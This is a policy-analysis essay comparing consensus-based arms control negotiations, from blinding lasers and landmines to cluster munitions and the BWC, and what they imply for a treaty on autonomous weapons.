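Most of the records are secret, and it is hard to compare members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) with non-members because almost every country has joined. The few that have not, such as Israel, and the signatories that have not ratified, such as Egypt and Syria, differ from members in many other ways. A state may also join because it has already decided against the weapons. Because the BWC has no inspections, outsiders who find few programmes cannot tell whether governments are obeying the ban or hiding their violations well. For autonomous weapons, researchers would need attack records and operating rules from many armies, rather than manufacturers' claims and photographs of wreckage.

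Even good evidence about the existing terms would not show what stronger ones would have done. In 2001 Mahley said that the BWC protocol would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, describe the years since as two wasted decades. They also quote Mahley, who admitted in 2010 that a protocol had never been a priority for senior American leaders and that officials who criticised other countries' proposals had not developed workable alternatives. This makes it seem less likely that the United States rejected the draft after a thorough search for something better. It does not prove that the draft would have worked, because no state ever received a visit under it and nobody knows whether Russia or China would have ratified it.

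The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest comparison, and its record supports both sides of the debate over inspections. Its inspectors have produced evidence about munitions in Ukraine that no BWC body could produce about a suspected germ weapon. But the United States accuses Sudan of using chemical weapons in 2024, so inspections have not stopped every suspected violation. Biological work is also harder to inspect than chemical work.

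Russia and the United States might have stayed out of a CCW protocol on autonomous weapons and kept building the weapons, or they might have become more cautious as their allies and suppliers accepted limits. If the protocol had required weapons to record how they selected targets, investigators might at least have been able to request those records after an attack by a state that had joined.

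## When the same rule allowed stronger terms

CCW members have adopted binding rules on other weapons by consensus, so consensus alone cannot explain why the CCW has no rule on autonomous weapons. Members banned blinding lasers in 1995, tightened the rules on mines in 1996 and created duties to deal with unexploded munitions in 2003. They then failed to agree on anti-vehicle mines in 2006 and on cluster munitions in 2011. Members adopted the latest protocol on 28 November 2003, as UNODA's *CCW Protocol V on Explosive Remnants of War* records, so some press reports are wrong to say that the CCW has produced no new law for thirty years.

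### Blinding lasers, 1995

A laser rifle can burn a person's retina from hundreds of metres away, and doctors cannot repair the damage. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) dates Sweden's first proposal for a ban to 1973. Sweden tried again, with Switzerland, at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), a few states interested in the weapons opposed the wording, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the ICRC, which campaigned for the ban, and she drew partly on her own experience of the negotiations.

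The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. At one, doctors compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation argued that being blinded was better than being killed. Officials from 22 countries attended the last meeting in a personal capacity. Participants disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding soldiers with lasers, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule anyway and suggested a CCW protocol.

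Supporters of a ban on blinding lasers got their opportunity in 1993, when France asked for a CCW review conference to tighten the rules on landmines. Only persistent Swedish pressure kept the agenda open to a new protocol. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers, and only the United States opposed any protocol on them. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and mark targets. The American delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a ban would create for these uses outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

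Blinding lasers began to look like a real prospect that spring, when the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away, in a programme worth about $250 million. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress urged the Pentagon to support a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind permanently and backed the negotiations.

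Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, explained that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. But Arkin reports that the Army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had all drawn up requirements for small laser systems by 1992, and that the Army awarded its first production contract at about the time Perry changed the policy. Outside pressure seems to have made the Pentagon re-examine how useful the weapons were, so its judgment that they had little military value was partly a result of the campaign.

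Delegates in Vienna had four half-day sessions to agree on a text. The United States wanted to ban lasers "specifically designed" to blind. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted a laser built both to disable sensors and to blind soldiers. At the ICRC's urging, delegates worded the ban to cover lasers with blinding as their sole combat function "or as one of their combat functions".

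A second draft article would have prohibited using any laser to blind people as a method of warfare. The United Kingdom and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the conference should worry about the victims of blinding, not about potential war criminals. The compromise requires states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanent blindness, including training their forces.

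The reluctant states also won an exemption for incidental blinding, including by lasers used against optical equipment. This could be a large loophole, because a laser aimed at someone looking through binoculars blinds the person without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding would be deliberate and therefore still illegal, but Arkin reads the text as protecting only the naked eye.

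Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so members left production out. Members accepted Austria's proposal to ban transfers but dropped its clause on consultations about compliance for lack of time.

Despite these gaps, governments changed what they were doing. The Pentagon announced on 12 October, the day before members adopted the protocol, that it had cancelled the Army's laser, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its product. Doswald-Beck calls the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that nobody had yet used in battle. The law article *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) says only that it was the first ban in over a century to precede a weapon's wide deployment. This narrower claim is safer because Britain had put a dazzling laser on some warships in the early 1980s.

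Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite this case, and it shows that CCW members can ban a weapon because of what they expect it to do. But a blinding laser was a single kind of device, and armies could give it up while keeping the lasers they used every day. Autonomous targeting is a function that engineers can add to drones, missiles and guns, and armies increasingly want it. The precedent fits best if the proposed ban covers only weapons that target people and still allows missile defences, much as the 1995 protocol still allowed rangefinders.

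### Mines, 1996

Members met in Vienna to negotiate on mines, and lasers were a side issue. The mine talks broke down there, and members needed two more sessions before they adopted an amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996.

The amended protocol also applies in civil wars. It lets armies keep anti-personnel mines but restricts how they build and use them. The mines must contain enough metal for a detector to find them. Those laid outside marked and guarded areas must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must make nearly all of any that fail to do so harmless within 120 days.

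The main concession allowed a state to put off the detectability and self-destruction rules for nine years after the protocol took effect. According to Human Rights Watch (2008), China, Latvia, Pakistan and Russia deferred the detectability rule, while Belarus, China, Pakistan, Russia and Ukraine deferred the self-destruction rule. This list is a reasonable guide to which governments found the rules burdensome, although a state could use the deferral without having demanded it.

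The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs later praised the protocol's provisions as its members' common understanding, reached through full discussion and consensus. Many other governments thought the protocol too weak, and within two years they had gone outside the CCW and negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines.

### Explosive remnants of war, 2003

Shells, grenades and bomblets that fail to explode can kill people for decades after a war. In 2000 the ICRC and the British organisation Landmine Action proposed a CCW protocol to deal with them. The review conference of December 2001 assigned the subject to a group of experts, and a year later members authorised negotiations on "a new instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

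The United States wanted a political document. It argued that binding rules would be complex and take too long, according to Maresca's *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war*. By June 2003 it was "virtually alone" in this position, the Arms Control Association reported, and its delegate, Edward Cummings, was objecting to any language with a legal character, including the verb "shall". The group kept its binding language, unlike the experts on autonomous weapons in 2026, and finished the protocol in three sessions, all that year.

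The United States could have blocked the protocol on remnants but let it pass. Boese reports in *Pact on Battlefield Munitions Reached* that, according to Cummings, Washington still preferred a political document but did not want to upset the other countries, and the text was consistent with existing American policy and practice. George W. Bush's administration had rejected the BWC protocol two years earlier, so neither the consensus rule nor the administration's general dislike of arms control treaties can explain both decisions. The protocol on remnants was much easier for the United States to accept because it had no inspections and required little that American forces were not already doing.

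The other members secured this agreement by weakening the text. A state must clear leftover munitions from the territory it controls after a war. If its forces leave munitions on someone else's territory, it must help with the clearance "where feasible", a phrase that lets governments interpret the duty broadly. Countries with munitions left from earlier wars wanted a right to have them cleared, but received only a right to ask for help. Switzerland proposed that munitions should work 98% of the time, but others rejected this as too expensive. Measures to prevent duds became voluntary.

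Members also left out the ICRC's proposal to ban the use of cluster munitions against military targets near concentrations of civilians. Russia and the United States argued that existing law was adequate. At the same meeting in November 2003, China, Pakistan, Russia and the United States blocked a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions (Human Rights Watch, 2003).

The protocol nevertheless had the support of all five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 36 notes that the United States, Russia, China and France have since accepted it. The United Kingdom had not ratified it when its government's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (2023) went before Parliament.

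Supporters of a binding instrument on autonomous weapons can take some encouragement from this history, because the 2002 mandate also left the legal form open. But that mandate used the word "negotiate", and the only important opponent of a binding text had little to lose from such a text.

### Anti-vehicle mines, 2006

The United States was on the other side of the next dispute. In 2001 it had joined Denmark in proposing a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, which 29 other states co-sponsored. The protocol would have required these mines to be detectable and, outside marked areas, to destroy or deactivate themselves. According to Reaching Critical Will, each mine would have had to contain metal equivalent to at least 8 grammes of iron, the minimum members had already accepted for anti-personnel mines.

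To win over opponents, the sponsors agreed to let armies keep using undetectable mines inside marked perimeters. Russia and China still said in 2005 that finalising an agreement would be "premature". Boese reports in *Anti-Vehicle Mines Proposal Falters* that Russia doubted the mines posed a serious humanitarian threat, while China objected to the cost and technical difficulty. American officials thought no other country would block the protocol if Russia and China agreed.

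At the review conference in November 2006, Belarus, China, Cuba, Pakistan and Russia again refused the proposal. Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munition, Anti-Vehicle Mine Limits Sought* reports that Pakistan believed it needed undetectable, long-lasting mines for its security. The Pakistani delegate denied that a few reluctant countries were to blame and said that "the ingredients for consensus were not there", according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 10th meeting* (2008). Supporters of the proposal could point to aid convoys that avoided roads where people suspected mines, but good casualty figures were hard to find.

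Australia, Denmark, the United States and 22 other countries then promised to follow the main restrictions as national policy, but China, Pakistan and Russia, whose mines were the main concern, did not.

The same conference did agree on a pool of experts to help members comply with the CCW. The conference's French president said this reopened a route blocked since the BWC protocol failed in 2001. That was an overstatement, since the experts would help only states that asked.

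### Cluster munitions, 2011

Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and the duds behave much like landmines. In 2006 Russia and the United States again opposed negotiating on them, so Norway began separate talks that led to a comprehensive ban in 2008. The United States changed its position in 2007 and called for a CCW mandate, which Article 36's *Cluster munitions and the CCW* describes as a reaction to the Norwegian talks.

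By 2011, CCW members had a draft that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and regulated newer ones. For another 12 years, states could have used newer models that failed the safety requirements. The United States strongly supported the draft and said it would remove more than two million of its own munitions from use. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave at least tacit support, though India had reservations, while Pakistan called the 1980 cut-off "arbitrary".

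This time most of the objectors wanted stricter rules. On the last afternoon the United States offered to delete the passages that seemed to authorise the use of newer munitions. Costa Rica, speaking for 50 states, answered that the text would still allow production of weapons known to cause unacceptable harm and would no longer regulate their use. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) shows that the president nevertheless asked whether anyone opposed the draft. Honduras expressed surprise at the question and offered to have Costa Rica's statement repeated.

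France had joined the comprehensive ban but defended the draft. Its delegate said that the draft would affect four to five times as many munitions as the ban alone, and that it would not legitimize the weapons it still allowed, just as a limit on emissions does not legitimize pollution below the limit. Opponents thought that a second, weaker treaty would give legal cover to states that wanted to keep using the weapons. They also feared setting a precedent, since states had never before adopted an instrument weaker than an existing one on the same subject (Human Rights Watch, *Cluster Bombs*, 2011). Ireland would have accepted binding commitments for states outside the ban if these were compatible with it, according to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2012).

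France was probably right that the draft would have added obligations for the largest producers, but it is less clear how much those obligations would have achieved. One diplomat doubted that anyone still intended to use munitions more than thirty years old, and American policy already met or exceeded the draft's requirements.

In the veto-player model, the 2008 ban made these 50 governments willing to object. If the CCW talks failed, they would still have their own strict treaty, which they thought the draft would weaken. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons were not willing to object in November 2026 because they had no treaty to fall back on.

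### Chemical weapons, 1992

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that states can agree on inspections by consensus. About forty countries negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, and completed the text in September 1992. Members must declare and destroy their chemical weapons and admit inspectors to relevant plants. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it.

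Circumstances were unusually favourable for the chemical weapons talks. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. The Cold War was ending, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stocks, agreed to stop production and destroy most of them. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped an American demand to keep a small reserve until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. Chemical companies helped to work out inspection rules they could accept, unlike many biotechnology companies in the BWC talks.

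The negotiators still had to make concessions. The United States had called for very intrusive inspections in 1984, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse. After Moscow accepted the principle in 1987, Western governments began to worry about their own secrets. The final text lets the inspected state shield sensitive equipment and papers. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

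The order in which states made their commitments may matter as much as the differences between chemistry and biology. In 1992 a government that refused inspections risked losing the entire ban on chemical weapons, including its rivals' promise to destroy theirs. In 2001 the United States could reject inspections and still keep the existing ban on biological weapons, so supporters of a protocol had much less to bargain with.

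The founding text of the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows members to vote on matters of substance. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to let the convention's inspectorate identify those responsible for chemical attacks.

### Conditions that recur

The table adds the BWC protocol and autonomous weapons to these six cases. The entries are rough judgements, and specialists would dispute some of them.

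| Case | Result | Value to major powers | Existing stocks | Definition | Need for inspection | Outside pressure | Relations among major powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1992 | Ban with inspections | Falling | Very large | Fairly clear | High | Strong | Unusually good |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Ban on use and transfer | Low after US review | Almost none | Narrow | Low without a production ban | Strong, including in Congress | Good |
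| Mines, 1996 | Limits, with deferral | Moderate | Very large | Clear | Moderate, but left out | Very strong | Good |
| BWC protocol, 2001 | Rejected | High value placed on biodefence secrecy | Officially none | Disputed | High | Moderate | Mixed |
| Explosive remnants, 2003 | Qualified duties | Little at stake | Large, but old remnants mostly exempt | Clear | Low | Moderate | Strained by the Iraq war |
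| Anti-vehicle mines, 2006 | Blocked | High for Russia, China and Pakistan | Large | Clear | Moderate | Weak | Cooling |
| Cluster munitions, 2011 | Blocked | High | Very large | Disputed | Moderate | Strong, against the draft | Mixed, but aligned on the draft |
| Autonomous weapons, to 2026 | No mandate for a treaty | High and rising | Growing | Disputed | High, with no agreed method | Strong in many states, weak in Russia | Very poor |

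In all four successes, the major powers gave up little that they still wanted at the time, or had years to adjust. This is the most consistent pattern in the table, and it helps explain why the three CCW agreements were fairly shallow, since members reached them by removing whatever a powerful state found burdensome.

Pressure helped when it came from people or states that the refusing government had reason to listen to. Congress and American campaigners could influence the Pentagon in 1995, and in 2003 the United States did not want to be alone in opposing its allies. The states under pressure over anti-vehicle mines were not alone in refusing, and they had much less reason to care what the sponsors thought.

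The other conditions match the outcomes less consistently. Large stocks did not prevent agreement on chemical weapons or mines. Anti-vehicle mines were easy to define, but the proposal to restrict them failed. Members adopted the 2003 protocol in the year the Iraq war began. The cluster munitions draft failed even though most of the major powers accepted it.

### How far eight cases can go

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of six conditions, which could combine in 64 ways even if each were simply present or absent. The cases also influenced one another. Governments that had seen the mine ban succeed outside the CCW were more willing to try the same with cluster munitions, and the cluster munitions ban then led to the deadlock of 2011.

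Military value is also easy to misjudge in hindsight. The US Army was buying blinding lasers in the summer of 1995, though they look unimportant now because states gave them up. Another problem is that the selection of cases leaves out ideas that never got a serious hearing. In 1994 Sweden proposed a protocol on naval mines and Switzerland proposed one on small-calibre bullets, and Doswald-Beck says both received very little attention.

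These cases also do not show that the decision rule was unimportant. In 2005 Boese reported that CCW members could force a vote but that the practice was discouraged. If they had voted on anti-vehicle mines, the sponsors would have had a good chance of adopting their protocol. It needed twenty acceptances to take effect, and it had 31 sponsors. Russia, China and Pakistan would probably have stayed out and kept their mines.

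## Ways around a blocked forum and what they cost

Governments that cannot get a rule past a consensus body can try another forum or a different procedure. They have four main options, and none can bind a state that refuses the result.

| Route | Who can start it | Agreement it needs | Whom it binds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate treaty | Any government that can attract others | Whatever the participants choose, often two thirds | States that ratify | Mine ban (1997), cluster munitions ban (2008) |
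| Vote in the UN General Assembly | Any UN member | A simple majority, or two thirds on important questions | States that ratify | Nuclear test ban (1996), Arms Trade Treaty (2013) |
| Optional add-on | An existing inspection body | Approval by its governing board | States that sign one | Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections (1997) |
| Special conference under Article 8 of the CCW | Any CCW member | 65 members to convene it, probably consensus to adopt a text | States that accept the protocol | No clear precedent |

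### The mine ban

In October 1996, five months after CCW members adopted their amended protocol on mines, 75 governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines met in Ottawa. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by challenging them to return and sign a treaty banning the mines by the end of 1997. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) recounts how Canada and a core group that included Austria, Mexico, Norway and South Africa led the process through four more conferences. Delegates adopted the treaty in Oslo on 18 September 1997. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the mines, and gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land.

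In Oslo, delegates could change the text by a two-thirds vote, but they never needed to. Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of a vote made them more willing to compromise. The conditions for taking part probably mattered at least as much. Only states that had signed a declaration promising to conclude a ban that year could participate fully, while others could observe. The United States took part and asked for several changes, including a geographic exception. The other states refused, and the United States did not join the treaty.

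The mine ban now has 162 members, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), compared with 128 for the CCW. Leaving the consensus forum therefore changed which countries took part without reducing their number. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States accepted the CCW's weaker mine protocol but have stayed outside the ban.

Most of the 162 members have done what the treaty requires, with 157 reporting that they have no stockpile. Together, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks that they should have destroyed.

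### What the non-members did

Campaigners argue that a ban also restrains states that never join, by making the weapon disreputable. The American record partly supports this. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that while outside the treaty the United States used anti-personnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It did not produce new ones, and it transferred none to other countries until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It also paid for more humanitarian mine clearance than any other country.

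The treaty does not account for all of this, since Congress had halted American exports of the mines in 1992. The restraint also depended on policy, which a government can change quickly. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on mine use and let commanders decide when to use types that deactivate themselves.

The latest *Landmine Monitor*, the campaigners' annual report, lists the United States as a possible recent user of landmines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes the evidence, which concerns anti-vehicle mines in Iran. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines.

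Other non-members have changed less. Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia all used anti-personnel mines during the period covered by Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), which listed twelve non-members that develop, produce or acquire the mines. A year later the campaigners counted fifteen that produce them or keep the option to do so, including Poland, which was a member until early 2026.

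### The European withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. The three Baltic states completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. They were the first countries to leave. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason.

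The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, more than a quarter of the number that treaty members have destroyed since the 1990s. Finland plans to start making one million in 2028.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war cannot complete a withdrawal. In July 2025 it announced it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has since made and used new mines, some of which it drops from drones.

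Giving up anti-personnel mines had little effect on most members' defence, but the five that left had given them up while Russia, their most dangerous neighbour, kept a large stock. Russian membership might not have reassured them, since a government willing to invade a neighbour might also break a mine ban. Outside the treaty, however, Russia had not even made a commitment under it to give up mines. Nearly all the countries that were members a few years ago remain, and Lebanon joined during a conflict of its own.

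### The cluster munitions ban

Norway copied the Canadian method in 2007, after CCW members refused to negotiate on cluster munitions. Forty-six states endorsed a declaration in Oslo that set the end of 2008 as the deadline for a treaty. A core group wrote the drafts itself and avoided the bracketed alternatives that had filled the BWC protocol. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the ban in Dublin by acclamation, although their rules again allowed a two-thirds vote.

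By October 2022 the ban had 110 members, according to Human Rights Watch, which knew of none that had used the weapons since 2008. Members had destroyed 99% of their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions. Lithuania left in March 2025. China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined.

The ban probably influenced some non-members in peacetime. The last American manufacturer stopped making cluster munitions in 2016, and the last known American use was a strike in Yemen in 2009. But Russia used them extensively in Ukraine from 2022, Ukraine used them too, and the United States began sending Ukraine its own in July 2023. American officials explained that decision at length, so the weapons had evidently become harder to defend.

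### Taking a blocked text to the General Assembly

Supporters of a blocked treaty may not need a new conference if the text has already been negotiated. In August 1996 India used the consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament to block a treaty banning nuclear test explosions. Australia submitted the same text to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India.

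The Assembly vote left a second veto in place, in the treaty itself. The test ban takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it, and India is one of them. At the end of 2025, eight of the 44, including China and the United States, had still not ratified it, and Russia had revoked its ratification.

Even so, nuclear testing has become rare. Between the Assembly's vote and the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear test explosions. India and Pakistan tested in 1998. North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and the treaty's monitoring network detected all six tests. Some of this restraint had other causes. The United States had already stopped testing in 1992, and computer simulations had reduced the need for tests.

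The Arms Trade Treaty also moved from a blocked forum to the General Assembly, but no single state could then stop it from entering into force. It requires governments to assess whether weapons they export might be used to commit serious violations of humanitarian law, and to refuse some sales. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a UN conference in March 2013. Five days later the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The treaty needed ratification by any 50 states to enter into force, which it did in December 2014.

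More than 110 states have joined the Arms Trade Treaty, including China in 2020. Russia and India have not joined, and the United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. The treaty leaves each government to judge its own exports, so joining has not always made governments strict. The United Kingdom, a member, kept supplying arms to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen.

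The Assembly can also start negotiations itself. In 2016, 123 states voted for a conference to ban nuclear weapons, and the conference adopted a treaty the next year, with only the Netherlands voting against and one state abstaining. Under a consensus rule, the Dutch vote would have blocked the treaty. The treaty had 68 members by October 2022, but no nuclear-armed state had joined, and none is known to have given up a weapon because of it.

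### An add-on for each state to accept

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) strengthened nuclear inspections without asking every country to agree. After the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. In May 1997 the agency's board, which has 35 member states and can decide by vote, approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places, sometimes with two hours' notice.

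Each government signs its own Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, so a state that dislikes the terms can refuse to sign but can't stop others from signing. More than 140 states have a protocol in force. In 2011, the main exporters of nuclear technology gave governments another reason to sign by generally making a protocol a condition for buying uranium enrichment equipment.

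Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have long declined to sign the protocol. Iran applied it voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, then stopped as its dispute with Western governments worsened, so the agency lost access in the country where many governments most wanted it. Refusal at least gives other states a reason to ask questions, though a government may refuse for reasons other than hiding a secret programme.

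BWC members would find the nuclear model hard to copy because they have no inspectorate and no board that could offer states an agreement. A few have opened laboratories to one another anyway. France invited foreign experts to review its biodefence work in 2013, and Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands held a similar exercise in 2015. These visits don't need the consent of other members. But they take place in countries that few people suspect, and Mahley objected to the visits in the 2001 protocol for the same reason.

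### Depth and participation

A government choosing between a strict treaty with fewer members and a weaker one with more can start by comparing how many weapons each would remove. Suppose the world has 100 weapons of some kind. If the members of a separate treaty own 20 and destroy them all, that treaty removes 20 weapons. If every owner joins a consensus protocol but gives up only one weapon in ten, the protocol removes 10. The protocol would remove more if the states willing to join the separate treaty owned only 5.

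The stigma of a ban may also lead non-members to give up some weapons. If they give up one in ten of the other 80, the separate treaty removes 28 in total. In general, if members own a share *s* of all weapons and non-members give up a fraction *k* of theirs, a complete ban removes a share *s* + *k*(1 − *s*) of all weapons. It does better than a universal protocol when that share is larger than the share the protocol would remove.

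The main weakness of this calculation is that it treats every weapon as equally dangerous, when the states most likely to use a weapon are often the ones that refuse to give it up. It also ignores changes over time, such as Poland's new mines, which would reduce *s*, and the change in American policy, which may reduce *k*. The strict treaty can also make the universal one harder to get. In 2011, members of the cluster munitions ban blocked a weaker CCW protocol.

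Political scientists have disagreed about how strict this trade-off is. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that a few committed states can start with demanding terms and admit others later, ending up with stronger cooperation than if everyone had joined at the start. The mine ban has grown this way, but the largest military powers are still outside it after almost thirty years. Michael Gilligan showed in 2004 that the trade-off can disappear if an agreement lets members accept different levels of obligation. The CCW already partly allows this, because states choose which protocols to join, but members must first agree on the text of each one.

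### A BWC protocol without the United States

In 2001 supporters of the BWC protocol could have tried at least two of these routes, by calling a separate conference or by taking Tóth's text to the General Assembly, as Australia had done with the test ban five years earlier. Unlike the test ban, Tóth's draft did not need any particular country's ratification to enter into force.

But the test ban text was finished, and the five recognised nuclear powers supported it. Tóth's text still had disputed clauses on export controls and investigations, so the Assembly would have had to settle them or adopt his compromises unchanged. China and Germany had wanted the protocol to wait for American ratification. Even if the Assembly had adopted the protocol, many governments might have declined to ratify it.

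A protocol would have been most useful if Russia and China had joined. Members could then have asked for an investigation of a suspicious outbreak in either country, which nobody could do under the BWC alone. But Russia had resisted outbreak investigations throughout the talks, and China had supported that position in 2001. If both had stayed out, inspectors would have mainly visited sites in Europe, Latin America and other places where few people expected to find a weapons programme.

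Even that smaller protocol would have created a staff experienced in biological inspections. The test ban's monitoring organisation has become useful even though the treaty has not entered into force, partly because the United States helps pay for it. A BWC organisation might have had no American funding, and it would have had to win the confidence of companies whose American competitors faced no visits.

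Some supporters might have hoped that the United States would join later, given a recent precedent. In April 1997, with President Clinton pressing for approval, the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention five days before it took effect. Delay would have denied the United States an immediate say in the new organisation and exposed its chemical companies to trade restrictions. The Bush administration, by contrast, had rejected the whole approach of the BWC protocol, and the Obama administration did not revive it.

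A protocol that included Russia or China would probably have been worth having even without the United States. A protocol without any of the three would have done little to verify compliance with the BWC and would have been useful mainly as practice for a wider system. Either would have left the existing ban in force, so the main risks were wasted money and false confidence.

### The votes on autonomous weapons

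Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have more votes than supporters of most earlier bans had at a similar stage. On 2 December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that arranged consultations in New York (Human Rights Watch, *UN*, 2025). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. Officials from 96 countries attended the consultations in May 2025, including at least two dozen from outside the CCW.

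On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with 163 states in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining, according to the Mexican newspaper Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The committee handles disarmament, and every UN member has a seat on it. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December.

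The United States and Israel opposed this resolution, though they had not voted against the 2024 one. The number of votes in favour hardly changed, even though the 2024 text had asked only for consultations. China abstained. It says it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured", according to Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, quoted in Excélsior.

An Assembly resolution cannot bind any army, but it could convene a treaty conference that decides by vote, as the 2016 resolution on nuclear weapons did with 40 fewer supporters. Some of the 163 governments that voted for negotiations might still balk at a conference that the United States and Russia boycotted, because their vote didn't require them to say where the negotiations should happen.

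### A majority call under Article 8

Stop Killer Robots has suggested using the Article 8 procedure, which would keep negotiations inside the CCW. Calling a conference takes 65 members, fewer than the 70 that Human Rights Watch counted in September 2026 as ready to negotiate.

The proposal would fall short if just six of the 70 changed their minds and no others replaced them. A government may also find it easier to join a statement in Geneva than to write to the Secretary-General asking for a conference that Washington opposes.

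The larger difficulty would be adopting the protocol. The wording of Article 8 would probably require the conference to do so by consensus, so Russia could attend and block it. Supporters could still start drafting treaty language without Russia's permission. They failed to get that chance in November 2026, when members agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. If Russia then blocked the result, they could take a finished text to the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did.

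### Leaving or staying

Campaigners have argued for years that the forum matters less than the result. In Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025), Elizabeth Minor, the campaign's head of policy, urged governments to consider all their options because of efforts to undermine the CCW. Outside the CCW, governments could decide by vote and set a deadline. They could also cover police use as well as use in war, and draw on human rights law and ethics, which CCW members removed from the experts' text.

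Human Rights Watch answered several objections to negotiating outside the CCW in 2022. To governments that worried about undermining the CCW, it replied that talks could continue there in parallel. It also pointed out that the CCW is not the only appropriate framework just because members called it "an appropriate framework" in 2019. Its answer on legitimacy is persuasive, since the mine ban treaty has more members than the CCW and the UN helps to run it.

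Its answer about the military powers is weaker. As Human Rights Watch noted, the absence of nuclear-armed states from the 2017 negotiations removed opposition to ambitious terms, but those states also kept their weapons. More than half of the countries with cluster munitions took part in the Oslo process, so the resulting ban at least covered many owners. A treaty on autonomous weapons would cover far less of the problem if the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all stayed away.

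Stigma might also work less well than it has for mines, because a drone's wreckage may not show whether its software chose the target. Both members and non-members could therefore deny using a banned weapon. A separate treaty could require its members to keep attack records, but not non-members.

Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the CCW talks, warned in March 2026 that waiting could let technology overtake governments. He also described a breakaway treaty as a risk if the review conference failed to agree (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). Both concerns are reasonable. Activists told CNA that armed forces have sometimes used drones that strike targets independently but have not deployed them widely (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Armies will probably find these weapons harder to give up once they have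 bought thousands and trained soldiers to rely on them.

The ICRC had urged governments to use the November conference to start negotiating a CCW protocol, which it called *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. After the conference failed to start negotiations, the ICRC said states "must find a way to deliver on the call by 163 states", Anews reported. That wording would allow negotiations inside or outside the CCW.

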